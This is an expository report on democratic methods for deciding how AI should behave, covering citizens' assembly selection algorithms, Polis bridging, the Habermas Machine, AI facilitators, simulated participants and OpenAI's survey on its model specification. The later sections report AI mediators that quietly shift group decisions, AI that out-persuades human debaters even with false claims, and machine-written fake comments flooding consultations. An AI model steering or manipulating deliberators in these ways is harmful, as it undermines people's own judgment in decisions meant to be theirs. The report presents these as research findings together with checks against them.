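Organisers begin by inviting thousands of people at random. Some use population registers, while others phone random numbers, which can be slow. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* cites a 2004 manual's warning that recruiting one juror would take 180 calls. People who accept the invitation join a pool of volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 2% to 5% of those invited typically respond, and that graduates are more likely to accept than others. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) adds that a simple lottery among these volunteers would therefore produce a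 panel that is far from representative.

Organisers correct for this with quotas. They may require a panel of 40 to include between 19 and 21 women, for example, and set similar limits for age, education and region. Suppose 200 of 300 volunteers are graduates, but only 40% of the population has a degree. A panel of 40 then needs 16 graduates and 24 people without degrees, so each graduate has an 8% chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 24% chance. The quotas make the panel more representative but give volunteers unequal chances of selection.

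If quotas covered only one trait, organisers could hold a separate lottery for each group. The ten real panels that Flanigan and colleagues examined had quotas on four to eight traits, which can make it hard for a computer to find even one panel that meets them all. Older software filled the seats one at a time, avoiding people who seemed likely to make a quota fail later. It usually found a panel but gave some volunteers almost no chance. In one case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats. Their average chance of selection was 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteer's was at most 0.03%. The volunteers with the lowest chances tended to have several traits that were overrepresented in the pool.

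Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, works out a fair lottery over possible panels before it chooses anyone. The fairest lottery gives the volunteer least likely to be chosen the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. LEXIMIN starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and calculates how likely each should be. It then keeps adding panels that make the lottery fairer, recalculating each time, until no further panel would help. In the case with 1,727 volunteers, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had used it more than 40 times.

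Organisers can also hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, they turned LEXIMIN's results into a list of 1,000 panels numbered from 000 to 999, with the more likely panels appearing more than once. Lottery machines then drew three digits to choose the panel. Volunteers could look up how many panels they and others were on, so someone on 47 of them knew they had a 4.7% chance. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) recommend such lotteries because the public can watch them, unlike an algorithm running on the organiser's computer. A fair draw doesn't prove that the organiser sent the invitations at random or chose sensible quotas, so outsiders would need to check those separately.

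LEXIMIN may choose from only a small number of panels, so some volunteers may nearly always serve together and others never. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. Organisers could do this by drawing 40 names at random and redrawing until the names met the quotas, but that would take far too long. The researchers wrote software that gets the same result faster, and it worked for 78 of 86 real cases. It gives volunteers less equal chances of selection than LEXIMIN does, but a second version lets organisers set those chances first and then makes the draw as random as possible.

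### What quotas cannot correct

Quotas on single traits don't ensure that combinations of those traits are well represented. A panel with the right numbers of women and young people may still have too few young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that adding a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible. Six traits with three categories each have 729 combinations, far more than the number of seats on a 40-person panel.

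Organisers may also forget a trait that turns out to matter. De Azevedo and Gölz tested this by leaving out one set of quotas, such as those for age, and checking how often the panels met them anyway. Their newer, more random method did better than LEXIMIN and similar algorithms, which had no chance of meeting many of the omitted quotas. This is a good reason to use their method, although it can't make up for a trait being rare among the volunteers.

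The most serious problem is that people who accept an invitation may think differently from demographically similar people who decline. Suppose half of people without degrees distrust AI companies, and those who do are twice as likely to volunteer as those who don't. Two-thirds of the volunteers without degrees will then distrust the companies. If a quota reserves 24 places on the panel for people without degrees, about 16 of them will distrust AI companies, rather than the 12 that would reflect the population.

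Organisers can reduce this bias with a quota on attitudes, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 for people's concern about climate change. They would need a reliable survey to set the right proportions. Quotas can't include people who never volunteer, though paying members and providing childcare may persuade more people to do so. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, says quotas only "supposedly" compensate for unrepresentative volunteers. That criticism is fair for quotas on attitudes but too harsh for those on gender and age.

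Volunteers also report their own traits. In the example above, a graduate who claimed to have no degree could triple her chance of a seat. Organisers can check someone's age or address easily enough, but checking that someone doesn't have a degree is harder, and checking an attitude is almost impossible.

### Surveys, panels and open calls

A large random survey is the best way to measure what people think now, but a poor way to find out what they would think after hearing the evidence, because most respondents spend only a few minutes on it.

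Small panels give people time to learn and reason. *A survey of methods for evaluating mini-publics* describes citizens' juries of 12 to 24 people who question experts over two or three days, while *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* gives a typical size of 25 to 35. In an hour, 24 people can speak for two and a half minutes each, but 500 would have about seven seconds each. Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, lists a German jury of 500 as the largest on record in 2000. According to Participedia, more members can make a jury seem more legitimate but also harder to run. Large assemblies usually divide into small groups, so people have time to talk but most don't hear most of the arguments.

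A small panel's vote is a poor guide to how the whole population would vote. If a panel of 24 splits 14 to 10, the margin of error is about 20 points, so the result is consistent with anything from 38% to 78% support. A developer that consults a panel this small should pay more attention to the members' reasons than to their vote. If they find a chatbot's warning confusing because it uses a legal term, the developer can fix the warning whatever the vote was.

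Open calls help find problems that nobody inside the organisation has noticed. A single blind claimant can show that a benefits chatbot doesn't work with a screen reader, and the council can fix it without knowing how many others have the same problem. But *Evaluating the use of citizens’ juries in food policy* warns that letting participants select themselves, while cheap, can produce a group with similar views. Organisers need to look for people who don't usually respond, or they'll hear about the same problems each time.

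### The Waves trial in Camden

Waves is a British experiment that combines open calls with a small panel. It is led by Demos, a cross-party think tank, which chose the London borough of Camden for the first trial. The trial dealt with care for older and disabled adults, and Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports the results.

The council opened an online questionnaire in September 2025, asking residents what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. It advertised on bus shelters, emailed tenants, worked with community groups, and offered a £1,000 prize draw. More than 1,200 people answered in five weeks; 67% were women and 29% were men.

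Nearly 800 of them said they were interested in doing more. The Sortition Foundation selected 50 of these by lot to be broadly representative of the borough, and 41 took part in three online sessions. They heard from experts and suggested 71 actions. In early 2026 the council published a summary and invited everyone to comment, and more than 550 people did. Thirty of the panel's members then returned to agree on what residents should expect from one another, care workers, the council and the government. Between 83% and 97% of them supported each set of expectations, above the 73% they had agreed would count as consensus.

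The lottery could correct the shortage of men, but it drew only from people who had already answered the questionnaire and wanted to do more, so residents with no interest in care had almost no chance of joining. The council could have reduced this bias by inviting randomly chosen households to join the panel. The later public consultation wasn't an independent check, because it was also open to anyone and 26% of its participants had answered the first questionnaire. When 11 panel members dropped out, the share of Asian members fell from 17% to 13% and the share of Black members from 12% to 10%. Because the panel was small, this means about three fewer Asian members and two fewer Black members.

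The technology was meant to let more people deliberate at lower cost, but it didn't work very well. One platform divided the panel into small audio groups that were supposed to run themselves. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that some groups sat in silence at first, though at least 83% of participants felt they had a chance to share their ideas. The platform gave each group ten minutes to discuss several of the 71 actions, and the council concluded that the resulting ranking lacked rigour. For the final sessions, the council used only Zoom, with human facilitators.

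Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), a report to the council's cabinet, attributes the high turnout to outreach and trusted community groups and says that technology alone doesn't guarantee it. Of the respondents to the first questionnaire, 59% had never taken part in a council decision before. The council still prefers to meet people in person or to combine meetings with online methods. It also found that it already did most of what the panel suggested, which showed that residents didn't know about its services, the kind of overlooked problem an open process can reveal.

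The trial gives much weaker support to the report's claim that "representative participation at scale and pace is possible". The participants were many and varied, but the process didn't show that they thought like the rest of Camden. In July 2026 the cabinet noted the panel's expectations and recommended a debate in the full council, according to the resolution in opengovernment.network's *We Care* (2026). New Local's *Making Waves* names South Staffordshire Council as the partner for a second trial.

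### Whether a second panel would agree

Supporters of citizens' juries claim that a jury recommends what the wider public would recommend if it had time to study the question. A single jury isn't enough to test this claim, because another might have reached the opposite conclusion. The best test would be to give several juries the same question about AI.

Suppose researchers choose ten panels of 41 people at random, give them all the same information, and ask each panel whether a benefits office should let AI reject claims without a caseworker's approval. If 60% of the public would support the policy after studying it, each panel still has about a 10% chance of producing a majority against. One such panel out of ten would be unsurprising, but four would be very unlikely from the draw alone, and would suggest that persuasive members or the way each discussion was run had affected the outcome.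 If the public were closer to evenly split, the panels would often disagree by chance, so researchers should also compare the size of each majority.

Existing studies don't establish whether different juries would reach the same decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* used two juries to study whether people would accept a less accurate AI system if it could explain its decisions. Two juries are too few, because even juries that decided by tossing a coin would agree half the time. When three Scottish juries considered wind farms, members' opinions changed most when they heard the evidence, but how much and in which direction depended partly on who was on the jury. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, changed participants' pseudonyms so that online juries could meet again without realising it. This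 design tests whether the same people would decide similar cases the same way, but not whether different people would agree.

A large AI company could afford ten panels. Camden's whole process had a delivery budget of £31,500, not counting staff time or evaluation, so ten similar ones would cost about £315,000 on the same basis. The researchers could have the developer write the information for half the panels and its critics write it for the other half. If the two halves reached opposite conclusions, whoever wrote the information would have more influence over the result than the people chosen to discuss it.

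## Whether a crowd can reach agreement: methods and experiments

A panel can mirror the population and study a question carefully, and each member can have a clear preference, but their votes may still not combine into a clear group preference.

### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose three people must advise a developer whether to release a new model to everyone now, delay it for six months, or restrict it to vetted customers.

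| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | Release | Delay | Restrict |
| Security engineer | Delay | Restrict | Release |
| Medical researcher | Restrict | Release | Delay |

All three rankings make sense. The shopkeeper wants the model now, but would rather wait than watch large companies get it first. The engineer wants time to fix flaws or, failing that, as few users as possible. The researcher expects to be a vetted customer and mainly wants to avoid waiting.

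The panel prefers releasing to delaying, delaying to restricting, and restricting to releasing, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the developer chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same other option. If the panel voted between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the order would choose the outcome.

Cycles like this needn't be common. If every ranking were equally likely, they would occur in about 6% of three-person panels and 9% of very large electorates choosing among three options. But the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids this kind of trouble entirely. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. He asked such a rule to meet three modest conditions:

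- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, so a third option can't reverse it.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all three for every possible set of rankings. Crowds can still agree, and some voting rules may still be better than others. Many sets of rankings cause no difficulty. For example, if the options run along a line from lax to strict, and each person prefers options closer to their own favourite, an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative.

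Discussion can help by getting people to order the options along the same line, even if they still disagree about which position on it is best. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean found in 2013 that participants' rankings moved closer to this pattern after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention.

Rules that use ratings instead of rankings also fall outside the theorem. But someone has to decide whether one person's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's, which is as hard as measuring how much an insurance clerk and a customer have at stake.

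### Eight points where people could choose

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply the theory of voting to AI itself. They treat an AI system as a rule for combining preferences:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

Here *X* is a user's request, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the stated preferences of *n* stakeholders, and *Y* is the system's answer. The stakeholders are like voters, and the possible answers are like candidates. For example, a chatbot might help school pupils choose a degree. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents want it to mention scholarships, and each university wants to be recommended.

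Many current systems give stakeholders no way to express a preference, which Bachmann and colleagues compare to "an even more extreme form of dictatorship". They also identify stages of development where people could have a choice.

| Stage | What people could decide |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether to build a system for this purpose, and what tests it must pass |
| Data collection | Which kinds of data to use or exclude |
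| Labelling | Which labels to use, and how to settle disagreements between the people who apply them |
| Choice of architecture | How to weigh accuracy against energy use or ease of explanation |
| Training objectives | What the system should be optimised to do |
| Fine-tuning | Which values the system should follow |
| Evaluation | Whether the finished system has passed its tests |
| Use | Which sources it may consult, and which principle wins when two conflict |

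Different stages suit different voting rules. For numerical limits, Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median, because extreme answers have little effect on it. Suppose five groups each state the highest share of valid claims that a benefits system may wrongly reject, and answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The median is 3%. If the last group exaggerated and said 90%, the median would still be 3%, but the average would rise from 6.2% to 20.2%.

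Voting theory also provides tests for a finished system, such as whether anyone gets a worse answer because they stated a preference. A developer could run the chatbot with and without the parents' request and count how often the parents preferred the answer given without it. Treating everyone equally isn't a sufficient test, since a system that ignores everyone would pass.

The framework doesn't settle who the stakeholders are or how much weight each should have, and nobody has yet tried it on a real system. Bachmann and colleagues also admit that developers could easily cite technical requirements to dismiss public views on architecture. The list is still useful for checking claims of public control, because a company that consults people only about values has involved them in only one of eight stages.

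### Polis and bridging

Polis is an online tool for finding statements that people on different sides support. As *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) explains, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or abstain on those written by others. The software then groups people who vote alike. When vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, used Polis to discuss AI regulation, the software found five groups. Organisers then invited people from different groups to discuss the statements that divided them.

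Bridging means ranking statements by how far they win support from groups that usually disagree. Polis estimates each group's level of agreement and multiplies the estimates together:

score = (1 + *A*₁)/(2 + *V*₁) × (1 + *A*₂)/(2 + *V*₂) × …

*A*₁ is the number of people in the first group who agree and *V*₁ is the number of votes from that group. The added 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from counting too heavily. If only one person in a group has voted and she agrees, the estimate is two-thirds instead of 100%.

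Suppose 1,000 people form groups of 600 and 400, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group of 600 | Group of 400 | Total support | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% agree | 20% agree | 62% | 541/602 × 81/402 ≈ 0.18 |
| Statement B | 60% agree | 60% agree | 60% | 361/602 × 241/402 ≈ 0.36 |

A has more total support, but B scores much higher on bridging. A developer that wants a rule most people in each group could accept should choose B.

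But a statement can have a high bridging score without majority support in every group. A third statement with 95% support in the larger group and 45% in the smaller would score about 0.43 and beat B. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a stricter score, the lowest level of agreement in any group, and B wins on that score by 60% to 45%. The stricter score gives every group something close to a veto, even a group that objects to a rule protecting someone else.

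The choice of groups matters as much as the formula. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* compares groups defined by traits such as age, religion and political party, whereas Polis groups people by how they vote on the statements. A statement about chatbots for children could win support from both Democrats and Republicans but divide parents from non-parents. Anyone who reports that a statement bridged a divide should therefore name the groups that were compared.

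### Five statements instead of one

Sometimes people disagree too much for any single statement to represent them. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and Parkes (2023) developed a way to choose a short list of statements that represents the range of opinions in proportion to their support. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, compares this to electing a committee where the candidates are statements. The difference from an ordinary election is that a language model can write new candidates.

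Suppose 100 people are to have five statements, one for every 20. The method looks for a statement and a group of 20 people such that the least enthusiastic person in the group likes the statement as much as possible. It assigns the statement to that group, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the resulting guarantee "justified representation". In this example, it means that if 20 people would all give some possible statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them must get a statement she rates 8 or higher. A large enough minority can't be ignored completely, but the guarantee is modest, since the other 19 may all get statements they rate below 8, and a group of 15 isn't protected at all.

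The proof also assumes that the method can always find the best statement for a group and predict exactly how each person would rate it. A language model can only approximate this, so Fish and colleagues tested the method on opinions about abortion policy. In a trial with a representative sample of 100 US residents, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the five statements. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but feeling represented by a list is easier than agreeing on a policy, because two statements on the list could contradict each other. Legislators would still have to choose between them.

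### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write a single statement that a whole group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The machine ran on a 2022 language model, so the results are an early benchmark and don't measure what current models can do.

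In groups of about five, each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a rule that can pick a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves, criticised the winner in writing, and voted on revised versions.

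To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator.

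The process also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, the equivalent of one group in five moving from 3–2 to 4–1. It didn't rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But views seemed to converge similarly when participants preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having someone draft a compromise, whether or not AI does it. The AI's clearest advantage was speed, as it took seconds and people took minutes.

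Minorities did fairly well. They made up 29% of participants on average, and the first drafts gave their opinions a weight of 29%. This rose to 36% after participants criticised the drafts.

The team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Views shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, for example, while views on Brexit didn't change. These participants didn't hear from experts, so the shifts don't show what the public would think after studying the evidence.

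*Towards Automating Deliberation* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role in deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democracy. The criticism is reasonable if citizens are meant to learn to live with their opponents, because participants never talked to one another. It matters less to a developer that wants a rule its users can accept.

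*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or a language other than English. Participants can criticise a statement they dislike, but they never see the drafts the system discarded because it predicted their preferences wrongly.

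### Newer experiments with AI facilitators

Another team at Google DeepMind tested whether AI facilitators help live discussions reach agreement (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*). They asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. Each group had five minutes to discuss its choices by text. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, groups held some discussions with a facilitator and some without. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants still preferred having them.

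Participants said they liked the facilitators mainly for making the discussion more inclusive. Yet Parisi and colleagues found that people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have concluded that its facilitator was working. But five minutes is very short, and every group already had a reason to agree, because agreeing more gave it more influence over the donations. AI might help more in a long meeting where people have no such incentive.

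*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested the use of AI before a group discussion instead of during it, by having some participants first reflect on their views with an AI system. During discussion, the distance between the most extreme opinions in each of their groups narrowed by 0.56 points, compared with 0.45 for a static alternative and 0.37 for a control group. Individuals changed their minds by about the same amount over the whole experiment in all three conditions, but those who used the AI made more of that change before meeting their group. The experiment can't show whether they had reasoned well or the AI had steered them.

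### Language models as stand-ins for people

Asking language models to play the participants would be much cheaper, but simulated people can agree far more readily than real ones. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated player began with a real player's answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% reached full agreement. The simulated versions of these groups did so 85% of the time in the model's ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

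The simulated groups sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words, 74% of the groups in reasoning mode did so unanimously. Shao also reports that simulated groups converged too little on a subjective task. Researchers therefore can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated result.

Between 24% and 57% of the 100 human groups reached full agreement, depending mainly on whether researchers counted a silent member's original answer. Anyone who claims that a panel "reached consensus" needs to explain how they counted the people who said nothing.

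Simulations also make different errors about different groups. In 2025, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to misrepresent groups and make their members seem too alike. An accurate overall result can hide such errors when they affect a small group, such as a minority that makes up 10% of the population.

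| | True support | Simulated support | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 63% | 60% | 3 points |
| Minority (10%) | 30% | 57% | 27 points |
| Everyone | 59.7% | 59.7% | 0 points |

A developer that checked only the overall figure would think that the simulation was perfect and that most of the minority supported a policy the minority actually opposed. Checking the simulation's results for each group requires surveying real people in that group, which removes much of the saving. Simulations are more useful for testing a questionnaire before real people answer it.

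Another method gives each real person an AI delegate that takes part for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user and then joins discussions while the user is away. The agents' opinions were more alike when they acted alone than when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written by agents acting alone began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but many had probably not looked, so the lack of revisions is poor evidence of consent.

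### Agreement that is too vague to use

A system that searches for maximum agreement will tend to find statements that don't commit anyone to anything. Almost everyone can agree that AI should benefit humanity, but far fewer would support requiring developers to wait 30 days for an outside auditor's report before each release, because a specific rule burdens someone.

Low and colleagues measured this on their website by comparing ten ways to produce a group statement. Two AI judges scored how well each statement represented participants and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how easily a policymaker could act on it. The website's usual method produced the most representative statements, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 for usefulness to policymakers. Asking a language model to be specific raised these scores to 3.9 and 2.9.

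The judges disagreed about how much representation the specific statements lost. One judge rated them as representing participants better than statements from a basic summary only 26% of the time. The other did so 87% of the time, close to the 93% it gave the website's usual method. A conflict between specific wording and broad support makes sense in theory, but the judges disagree too much to establish its size. Measuring it would require people to rate the statements.

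### False participants

Open consultations can attract large numbers of fake responses. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for the repeal, funded by broadband companies, had submitted 8.5 million, often using real people's names without permission. One college student who opposed the repeal had submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

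Investigators can often spot fake comments by their repeated text, but a language model can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 machine-written comments to a government consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all it received. People he tested afterwards couldn't distinguish such comments from human ones. He withdrew the comments he had submitted so they wouldn't affect the decision.

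Bridging makes this kind of fraud harder but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier Polis example, Statement B scored 0.36 and Statement A scored 0.18. Suppose someone added 80 fake accounts to the 1,000 real participants, and these accounts voted like the smaller group on other statements but supported A and opposed B. Both scores would then be about 0.30, with A very slightly ahead. For this to work, the fake accounts would have to imitate the smaller group well enough for the software to place them in it.

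An organiser can stop most of this by verifying identities or by inviting a random sample and giving each person a single login. Both make it harder to take part anonymously, which may deter an employee who wants to criticise their employer's use of AI. An organiser could reasonably accept anonymous suggestions but count votes only from verified people.

### Mediators that steer

The AI facilitators in Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment shifted the share some groups allocated to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, even though they didn't increase agreement. Participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators had this influence, so they were unlikely to notice it or complain.

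AI can be much more influential when it tries to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems changed people's political views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, participants could each give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

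AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

The experiments tested AI that was trying to win an argument, not a mediator instructed to be fair. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements from the Habermas Machine had shifted people's views. But mediation gives a model many chances to persuade, and a small bias could affect a large consultation. Human facilitators have different biases that may partly cancel out, whereas a single model could push thousands of groups in the same direction. Participants may also use AI to polish what they write to one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective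 Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show that a network can amplify biases introduced this way.

Organisers could check for steering by randomly assigning groups to different AI models or to human facilitators. If groups with one model consistently reached different conclusions from the rest, that model would probably be influencing them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that keeping a mediator's messages short would also help, because short messages have less room for large numbers of claims.

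### How to recognise a real agreement

An agreement is more convincing if its wording is specific enough that someone could break it. "Chatbots should protect children" is too vague for a developer to act on. A more specific version is "Chatbots should not hold romantic conversations with users under 18", which a developer could follow and a parent could check. Organisers should hold the final vote on the specific wording and report the result for each group, since a popular statement may lose some support when a language model makes it more specific.

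Agreement should also last. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes studies that question participants again long after a deliberation, often alongside people who didn't take part, because news about AI could change everyone's views in the meantime. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted people again after five to ten months. Agreement from an AI-mediated assembly would be a poor basis for a rule meant to last for years if most of it disappeared that fast.

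Finally, people should still agree once they know a proposal's drawbacks. Suppose 80% of each of two groups want independent tests before any powerful model is released. Organisers then add that testing would delay a model useful for medical research by six months, and support falls to 75% in one group and 35% in the other. The groups agree that testing is good but disagree about whether it is worth the delay. Organisers should therefore ask people to rank the proposal, including the delay, against its main alternatives, such as releasing the model to vetted researchers during the tests. If the proposal wins a majority in each group against every alternative, and does so again six months later, a developer can fairly say that people agreed to it.

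## What companies and governments did with the answers they collected

Even a specific and lasting agreement changes nothing if the organisation that asked for it ignores it. Companies and governments have asked thousands of people how AI should behave or be governed, but have nearly always kept the right to disregard the answers.

### Six levels of power

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) describe six Democracy Levels, which measure how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a public process. They took the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the car. Their example is a set of rules on how an AI system may persuade people.

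| Level | What the public process does | How a company would get its rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations, and the company does what it likes with them |
| L2 | Writes the decision | The panel's rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them in a way it fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes the decision | The company must follow the panel's rules if they are feasible |
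| L4 | Makes decisions that start automatically | A panel with binding power meets whenever a set condition arises, such as plans for a new model |
| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies that check one another also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Consultation is at L1. At L2 the organisation loses the option of doing nothing, because the rule takes effect unless it uses its veto.

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were unrepresentative or poorly informed, so they assess the quality of a process separately from its power. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on its social networks. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which puts them at L4, but its membership wasn't designed to be representative of the public. Its advice on general policy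 is only at L1.

Facebook's old user votes began automatically once a proposal attracted more than 7,000 comments, so they would have been at L4 whenever turnout reached 30%. Facebook could still abolish the votes, because an organisation gives up control of the process only at L5.

### OpenAI's survey on how its models should behave

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of its survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, describes earlier, similar pilot studies with about the same number of people.

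OpenAI asked each participant to review between 5 and 20 invented chatbot requests rather than read its model specification, which is very long. The requests covered subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request, participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking. A model had written three of the answers to reflect different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. Participants also rated a list of criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

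One of these requests in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) comes from a manager who thinks women are "too emotional" for leadership and asks how he can avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants gave positive ratings to warning him about the legal penalties and negative ratings to helping him, even in legal ways. They also gave positive ratings to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone, although few answers could do both.

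To compare these preferences with its rules, OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the specification. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI found high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreement on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI concluded that people "largely agree" with its specification, which somewhat overstates the evidence. An average of 80% can hide serious disagreement on a few subjects. Suppose agreement is 85% on nine-tenths of the requests and 35% on the remaining tenth, about politics and sex. The average would still be 80%, but on the contested subjects the rules would usually conflict with what people want.

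The model that did the ranking had also learned from data about human preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers whatever the specification said. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced it. OpenAI could measure the effect by giving the model different rules, or none, and checking how far the agreement falls. If it stayed near 80%, that would show that the model is good at predicting what people like, but it would show little about the rules.

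### From rankings to new rules

A ranking shows which answer people prefer but not how to rewrite a rule, so OpenAI tried two ways of drafting proposals. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the specification, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed, but a researcher can't read every response if a million people take part.

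OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals alongside its safety policy, its product plans and risks that the survey hadn't covered. They adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short secondary account, lists the main outcomes. The right-hand column of the table shows what was in the version of the specification that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October.

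| What many participants wanted | OpenAI's response | Specification two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted, as a clarification | Allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Still barred |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Still barred in most contexts, though OpenAI was "exploring" how to allow it |

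OpenAI had said that it was less likely to change rules with higher authority, and the outcomes were consistent with this. The bans on tailored political persuasion and on erotica are among the rules that users and developers can't override. The change on political content for a broad audience clarified an existing permission, so it was a much smaller step for the company.

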